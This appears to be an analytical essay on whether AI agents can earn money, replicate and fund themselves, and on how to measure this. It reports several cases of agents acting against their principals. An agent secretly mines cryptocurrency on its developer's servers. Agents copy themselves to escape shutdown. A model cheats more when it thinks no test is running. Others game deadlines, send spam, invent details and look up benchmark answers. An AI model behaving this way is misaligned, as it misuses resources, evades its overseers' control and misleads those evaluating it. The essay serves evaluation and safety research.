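Crime could let agents skip the steps they find hardest, because a thief needs neither customers nor a good reputation. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for a harmless purpose could drift towards spam, phishing or other fraud if it learns that these pay better. Unlike ordinary malware, which repeats what its author wrote, an agent could improve its methods as it went. Training an agent to respect the law should make this drift less likely, but they think it can't rule out fraud if dishonesty keeps paying over a long period.

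In December 2025, Anthropic published a study that estimated how much money AI models could take by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which often hold cryptocurrency. The researchers worked in simulations and took no real money. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together found ways to take funds worth $4.6 million from contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended.

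In a second part of the study, GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws and found two that it could exploit, for a total of $3,694. Inference for the whole search cost $3,476, so the agent would have covered its inference cost with $218 left over, a margin of about 6%.

This is a narrow success, and two finds are too few to estimate a reliable income. A real thief might also lose the money to a faster rival or have it frozen when trying to spend it. But the models are now more than a year old, and a newer one could make the same search cheaper or more successful. The owners of the contracts can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first, which would shrink this source of income.

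### Agents that nobody told to earn

Nearly all the evidence about agents making money comes from agents that were told to make it. This shows what agents can do, but not that they would seek money for their own purposes. Qu and colleagues don't assume that they would. Their self-sovereign agent pursues a goal that its developer chose, such as steady revenue, and keeps that goal even if the developer disappears, so even an entirely obedient agent could become hard to stop.

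Seeking resources without being asked is a different risk. An agent with almost any goal might conclude that more money or computing would help. A Qwen agent did something like this on a small scale when it paid for a second email provider after its first one limited its messages. But the other agents in the same test showed little sign of a compulsion to accumulate resources. One of them waited for more than 40 hours even though the contest was to make as much money as possible.

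A research team at Alibaba reported a more worrying case from the training of an agent called ROME. After a firewall flagged suspicious activity on the training servers, the team found that the agent had been using some of their computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Its instructions did not mention mining. The team considered the behaviour a side effect of the trial-and-error training that taught the agent to use tools.

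The mining is real evidence that an agent can start acquiring resources unprompted, and it happened outside any test of that ability. It is much weaker evidence that the agent had a plan for the money. A person who mines cryptocurrency on an employer's computers usually means to spend it, but an agent in training may stumble on an action and repeat it without any further aim. The mining also used Alibaba's electricity and hardware, and an agent that had to pay for both might well have lost money.

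The Fudan team tested directly whether agents would replicate unprompted. In one scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down. In some trials, the agent decided to copy itself first so that it could keep pursuing its long-term goal. The researchers hadn't told it to replicate, but they had designed the situation to give it a reason to. In another scenario, they explicitly told agents to avoid being shut down, so successes there are evidence only of ability.

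### How close self-funding agents are

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, and cite the 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index as one reason for doubt. That rate has since risen to 15.8%. The table compares the steps an agent would have to complete.

| Step | Best evidence so far | Result |
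|---|---|---|
| Build something to sell | Three models put 15 companies online in 77 hours | Usually succeeds |
| Sell to strangers | The same companies made 12 sales | Sometimes succeeds |
| Cover all costs from sales | Every company in both real-money start-up tests lost money | Fails |
| Obtain accounts and sign contracts | People supplied most of them | Mostly depends on people |
| Copy itself to an available machine | 11 of 32 older models did so in a laboratory | Often succeeds |
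| Rent machines with its own earnings | No agent in these tests earned enough | Not yet shown |

Several common objections to the prediction are weaker than they seem. Strict rules at large cloud companies would make independent agents rarer, but an agent could move to a less careful provider or another country. Legal penalties would deter most companies, but not a developer who anonymously releases an agent as an experiment or to cause harm. Qu and colleagues also argue that even a few such agents could matter a great deal, as early malware did.

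These replies are persuasive against the view that self-funding agents are impossible, but they don't show that such agents will arrive soon. That depends largely on how independent the agents must be. An agent that earns $200 a week through accounts its owner opened may already exist, and cheaper inference will make more of them possible. An agent that finds its own customers, opens its own accounts, pays for its own copies and replaces its business when the income stops would have to succeed at several steps that agents now fail, so progress on sales alone would not be enough.

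### Developers' safety thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions they promise to take if a model acquires them. Pan and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed self-replication without human help at the highest level of risk. OpenAI listed it as a critical risk under "model autonomy". DeepMind called it "self-proliferation", and Anthropic called it "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes surviving without human support.

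By then the frameworks had begun to give this ability less prominence. Anthropic's October 2024 revision had replaced its replication threshold with one focused on automating AI research. In April 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication and adaptation from the risks it formally tracks to a list of possible risks that need more research. One argument for this change is that a model able to do advanced AI research would be dangerous whether or not it could cover its own costs. An argument against it is that a much weaker model could still cause trouble if it could support itself and nobody could easily switch it off.

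A good threshold would combine income and replication, because an agent capable of both is more dangerous than one capable of only one. A limit on income alone would cover a harmless agent that runs vending machines for its owner, and a limit on replication alone would already cover a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 that can't earn anything. A test for the combination would require an agent to pay for its own copies out of what it earns. A developer could run it in a closed simulation with realistic computing prices and a provider that tries to shut the copies down.

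## What the measurements miss

Most tests of agents in business have faults that make the agents look better or worse than they are, so the results are hard to interpret. Researchers could correct most of these faults, though sometimes at considerable expense.

### Rare successes

All fifteen companies in the 77-hour test lost money. If one new business in twenty succeeds, an agent that matched this rate would still have a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of failing in all of fifteen independent attempts.

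If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

**log 0.05 ÷ log (1 − p)**

At a success rate of 5%, this comes to 59 attempts.

Fifteen failures make a high success rate unlikely. If the true rate were above 18%, the chance of all fifteen companies failing would be less than 5%. But each model started only five companies, and by the same standard, five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Companies run by the same model may also repeat the same mistakes, so they provide less information than independent ones.

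Average profit is just as unreliable when a few successes pay for many failures. If 19 out of every 20 companies lose $200 each and the other earns $10,000, the average profit is $310 per company, but a sample of fifteen has a 46% chance of containing only companies that lose money.

Running more companies would help, but counting events that happen more often than success, such as sales, is cheaper. In Andon Labs' figures, the $114 gap between the average losses of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be luck, since a single company, Same Day Funeral Programs, raised Fable's average loss from $128 to $203. The difference in sales between Fable and Gemini 4 Neon is less likely to be luck. Fable made 11 sales and Neon only one, although Neon spent 82% as much. If both models were equally good at turning spending into sales, Fable would have had less than a 1% chance of such a large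 lead.

Simulations are much easier to repeat. Pan and colleagues calculated the reliability of scores in Business Arena, their simulated shop, on a scale from 0 (differences in scores come entirely from chance) to 1 (they come entirely from the models). Reliability was 0.63 for a single run, 0.89 for an average of five runs and 0.94 for an average of ten.

An owner with only one shop also cares how much the results vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in Business Arena, but its results varied about twice as much as Claude Fable 5's, and one of its ten runs lost money, while none of Fable 5's did. A cautious owner might reasonably choose Fable 5, even though it earned $24,000 less on average.

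### Too little time

The test lasted 77 hours, which is too short for most customers to come back, so it can't show whether a business will keep its customers or have to pay for new ones every time. Rescheck Desk, Fable's permit-report company, spent about $450 and earned $316 from four sales. If each sale had led to one more at the same price, without further spending, the company would have made $182 before inference costs. Builders may well need such reports regularly, while few people need funeral programmes twice in a year.

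Short tests also rule out some businesses. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that published a breathing-exercise app on Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, but Apple took ten days to approve it. If an agent in the 77-hour test had chosen to sell an iPhone app, time might have run out before it had anything to sell.

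Income can look too high as well, because refunds and payment disputes may arrive weeks after a sale. A test lasting several months would solve most of these problems. Hiding the end date from the agent would also help, because it would keep the agent from running the company down for profit just before the deadline, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the simulation CEO-Bench.

### No human comparison

None of the real-money start-up tests included human founders with the same capital, rules and hours. Without them, it is hard to say whether Fable's conversion rate of 1.7% was poor or fairly normal for a three-day-old website.

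Agents and people are difficult to compare under equal conditions, because an agent can work for 77 hours without sleep, while a person has contacts and established accounts. Researchers could test two groups of people, one using their own names and contacts and the other starting with new accounts and an empty inbox, as the agents did. If the second group did much worse, lack of access would probably explain a good part of the agents' failure too.

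### Scores and rules that change behaviour

Counting unspent money in the score rewards agents for not trying, as in Astra's win. But leaving it out rewards waste, such as the last-minute order for 50 testers in Bottleneck Labs' first test.

Charging interest on the capital would hardly matter in a short test, since 77 hours of interest on $1,000 at 10% a year is only 88 cents. It would be better to publish the score for doing nothing alongside the other scores, and to compare companies only after each has attracted, say, 200 visitors. At Fable's $2.64 per click, that would cost $528. A site with Fable's conversion rate would have only a 3% chance of making no sales from 200 visitors, so making none would be evidence of a lower rate.

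The rules on how agents may sell can matter as much as their scores. Andon Labs did not let agents contact strangers, although many real companies find their first customers that way. US law allows unsolicited commercial email if it is honest, gives a postal address and lets people opt out. But the ban is understandable, because Bottleneck Labs had no such rule and its seven agents sent 2,797 emails. As a compromise, researchers could let each agent send 20 individually written messages a day and have a person check them for false claims. They could keep the ban for half of the companies to measure how many sales it prevents.

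### Unrecorded help

An agent that needs a person every few hours isn't running a business alone, but few tests report how much help people gave. Faisal reports that Astra asked for help 21 times in the 77-hour test, but it is unclear how many requests were granted.

Kapoor and colleagues kept better records. They told their agent which tasks it could hand to a person, such as passing a website's check for robots, and counted any unnecessary requests for help. The agent made one because it could not find the login details they had given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers when it should have asked for the real one, and the researchers did not notice until later.

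They also recorded their own preparation, which took about eight hours and $50. At $40 an hour, that time was worth $320, almost thirteen times the $25 the agent spent building and submitting the app. Someone publishing a thousand apps would need to do this work only once, but for a single small business it could be one of the largest costs.

Charging agents for help would make their results easier to compare. Andon Labs already charges the agents that run its office vending machines a fee when staff order goods or restock for them. If each of Astra's 21 requests had cost $20, its average loss would have risen from $89 to $173 per company.

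### Whether simulations predict reality

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that Business Arena does not show whether an agent could update a live online shop or manage a real inbox. They still give good reasons for testing agents in a simulation first. Mistakes in a live business waste real money and can mislead customers, and researchers can't repeat a live test under the same market conditions.

Profits in these simulations are a poor guide to real profits. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 19 in Vending-Bench 2 and doubled it in Business Arena, but it earned nothing from customers in either of Bottleneck Labs' real-money tests. Both simulations provide a steady supply of customers, while the agent in the real tests had to find its own.

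Advertising is also far more profitable in Business Arena. When Pan and colleagues ran fixed strategies there, even careless advertising added $4.94 to the shop's final worth for each dollar spent, and small, careful campaigns added $21.45. Fable 5.2's real companies took in 41 cents for every dollar they spent.

A simulation could still be useful for choosing between models if it ranked them correctly. Four models appear in both Business Arena and the top ten of the September leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs publishes. GPT-5.6 Sol leads in both tests, but the order of the other three is reversed. In Vending-Bench 2, GLM-5.2 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and all three are within $800 of each other, which is less than the spread in any one model's results. In Business Arena, GPT-5.5 finished with more than twice as much as GLM-5.2, a gap too large to be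 chance. Fines for missing permits explain about 30% of that gap, so the two tests seem to reward partly different skills.

Comparing simulations with the 77-hour test is harder because most of the model versions differ. The table shows how the highest-ranked model from each company did.

| Company | Vending-Bench 2 | Business Arena | Average profit with real money | Revenue with real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
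| OpenAI | 1st (GPT-6 Astra) | 2nd (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1st (−$89) | 3rd ($0) |
| Anthropic | 2nd (Claude Opus 5) | 3rd (Claude Fable 5) | 2nd (−$203) | 1st ($698) |
| Google | 3rd (none in the top ten) | 1st (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 3rd (−$256) | 2nd ($128) |

Vending-Bench 2 ranks the three companies in the same order as their average profits with real money, but a random ranking would match that order one time in six. Business Arena ranks them in a different order. If revenue replaces profit as the real-money measure, each company comes first in one of the three tests, second in another and third in the remaining one.

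Even models from the same company can perform very differently. Fable 5.2 did poorly in Vending-Bench 2, unlike Opus 5, yet it made 11 of the 12 sales in the 77-hour test. It ordered cautiously in the simulation but spent more real money than either competitor.

These results are too few to show whether either simulation predicts success with real money. A proper comparison would run the same versions of at least five models both in simulation and with real money. With five models, the two rankings would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for a match.

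### Agents that suspect a test

Fable 5.2's poor result in Vending-Bench 2 may be due more to suspicion than to poor business sense. 新智元 reports that the model suspected the businesses it dealt with were fake. Some wariness was justified because, according to the test's description, suppliers may cheat or go out of business and customers may demand refunds.

This kind of suspicion seems to be growing more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audits of its own models. Investigators examined a model's internal activity to check whether it treated a situation as a test and let this shape an important choice. They found strong evidence of this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic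 for saying little about how the model's behaviour changes as a result.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But if the effect holds for other tasks, an agent that treats simulated suppliers honestly could still cheat real ones.

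Kapoor and colleagues think that hiding a test from a leading model is increasingly futile, so they told their agent it was being tested. They argue that an agent that succeeds has shown its ability whether or not it knew about the test. Their argument is convincing for successes, but an agent that fails because it is suspicious may be capable of more than its result shows. They also accept that awareness of a test is a bigger problem when measuring honesty.

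Researchers could run the same simulated business with and without a sentence identifying it as a test, and compare profits and conduct. Tests in real businesses avoid part of the problem, because an agent is correct if it believes its customers are real.

### Costs and harm that profit leaves out

Andon Labs left inference costs out of its ranking in the 77-hour test, so even a small profit would not have shown that a company could cover its costs. But including inference costs can also mislead if the scaffold is wasteful. Publishing the breathing app cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved the app. Hourly checks would have been almost as useful and much cheaper.

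The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton, addresses similar omissions in tests of coding, web browsing and customer service. It reports agents' running costs as well as their accuracy. The researchers also examined logs and found agents taking shortcuts, such as searching online for a benchmark's answers. The leaderboard now covers reliability too. On one set of airline customer-service tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% for accuracy, 0.81 out of 1 for consistency and 0.97 for safety. Researchers testing business agents could publish the same kind of information alongside profit.

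A score based on profit can also reward harm. If one stranger had mistakenly paid even a $49 invoice from Bottleneck Labs' Qwen agent, and nobody had intervened, that agent would have had the highest revenue of the seven. Profit also leaves out the time people spent dealing with the agents' emails. If each of the 2,797 emails took 30 seconds to read and delete, the agents wasted about 23 hours.

A better test would record complaints, refunds, false statements and unwanted messages. Researchers could subtract the harms that are easy to price, such as refunds, from profit and list the others separately. Subtracting every harm would be a mistake, because an agent with enough sales could then make up for fraud.

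Even honest profit may be income that moved from one business to another. The builders who bought from Rescheck Desk might otherwise have paid another company for the same report. If three of the four would have done so, about $237 of Rescheck Desk's $316 in revenue came at a competitor's expense. Asking customers what they would have done otherwise would give a rough estimate of this displacement.

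### Thousands of agents with one idea

A test of one agent shows little about what happens when thousands of people give similar agents the same instructions. Suppose builders buy 40 permit reports a day online at $79 each, for a total of $3,160. Bottleneck Labs' agents cost about $133 a day each to run, so at most 23 agents could cover their inference costs from these sales, even if advertising were free and nobody cut prices. If 100 agents shared the market equally, each would take in about $32 a day and lose about $101.

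In practice, the agents would probably lose more, because they would bid against each other for the same advertisements. Such crowding is plausible, since 1,544 accounts in the memecoin trading study bought the same token within an hour.

The effects can also reach people outside the market. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about their result a month before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps. Each app would cost $25. Apple would have to review all of them, and people looking for a good breathing app would have more bad ones to search through.

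Researchers could measure crowding in a simulation by running 1, 10 and 100 copies of an agent in the same market. In Business Arena, for instance, they could gradually replace the 60 scripted sellers with copies of the model they are testing. With real companies, they could start by asking a model for a business idea 100 times and counting the different ideas it suggests.

### Where the idea came from

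Few tests record whether the opportunity an agent pursued was new. Sales alone can't show this, because an agent can make money with an idea taken from an online list of side jobs. Such an agent may be good at exploiting opportunities even though it has discovered very little.

Researchers could answer much of the question by saving every page the agent read before it chose its business, along with the ideas it rejected. Someone else could then search for companies already selling the same thing at a similar price. If permit reports appeared in 40 of the 100 ideas from the crowding test, Rescheck Desk would look more like a standard suggestion than a discovery.

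Bottleneck Labs has made some of this possible by publishing complete logs of its seven agents, including their reasoning. Anyone could use the logs to trace the origin of CodeProbe, the Qwen agent's software-checking service.

### The case for open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, can overstate or understate what agents can do. Developers can train models on very similar tasks, which makes high scores easier to reach. But an agent can also fail because a website asks it to prove it is human, even if it could have done the rest of the task.

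They recommend adding what they call open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting, let people help with incidental obstacles, and study the logs in detail. The examples they review include Anthropic's office shop and AI Village. The purpose is to find out what agents can do under favourable conditions, so that companies and governments have some warning before these abilities become common.

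Kapoor and colleagues accept that such studies are small and hard to repeat. A single run can't show which of two models is better, and the internet may have changed by the time someone tries again. Logs can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will miss things.

One published app is enough to show that an agent can publish an app with very little help, but one profitable company would be much weaker evidence of business ability, because a lucky order or a single generous customer could account for the profit. Open-world evaluations are therefore better at finding what stops agents than at measuring how often they make money. Bottleneck Labs' first test, for example, showed how difficult it was to reach customers.

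### A better experiment

A more informative test would start 60 companies run by agents and 60 run by people, and follow them for three months. Sixty attempts are just enough to detect a success rate of 5%. Spreading the start dates over the year would keep Christmas from affecting every company.

Each founder would receive $1,000 in capital and the same legal ways to sell. People would earn $30 an hour for ten hours a week, or $3,900 over 13 weeks, and each agent would have the same amount to spend on inference. That is $43 a day, about a third of what Bottleneck Labs' agents cost, so the agents would have to stop running when they had nothing to do. The experiment would cost $588,000 before staff and overheads. This is more than the $469,625 that Open Philanthropy first announced for a moneymaking benchmark, but many AI companies could afford it.

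The researchers would define success in advance, for example as earning enough in the third month to cover all of that month's costs, including wages or inference. An independent bookkeeper would keep the accounts and charge both groups for outside help. Someone would monitor messages to customers and stop any company that broke the law. The researchers would record where each idea came from and publish the logs after removing customers' personal details.

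Such an experiment would usually detect a large difference, such as a success rate of 5% for agents and 25% for people. It could not reliably distinguish 5% from 10%, which would take about 430 companies in each group. Adding a third group of 60 people who use agents would raise the cost by at least half. That might be worth the money, because people with agents are probably a greater threat to existing businesses than agents on their own.

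The AI model behind the agents would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared. But the human results would remain a useful baseline for a year or two, so researchers could test newer models by repeating only the agents' half of the experiment.
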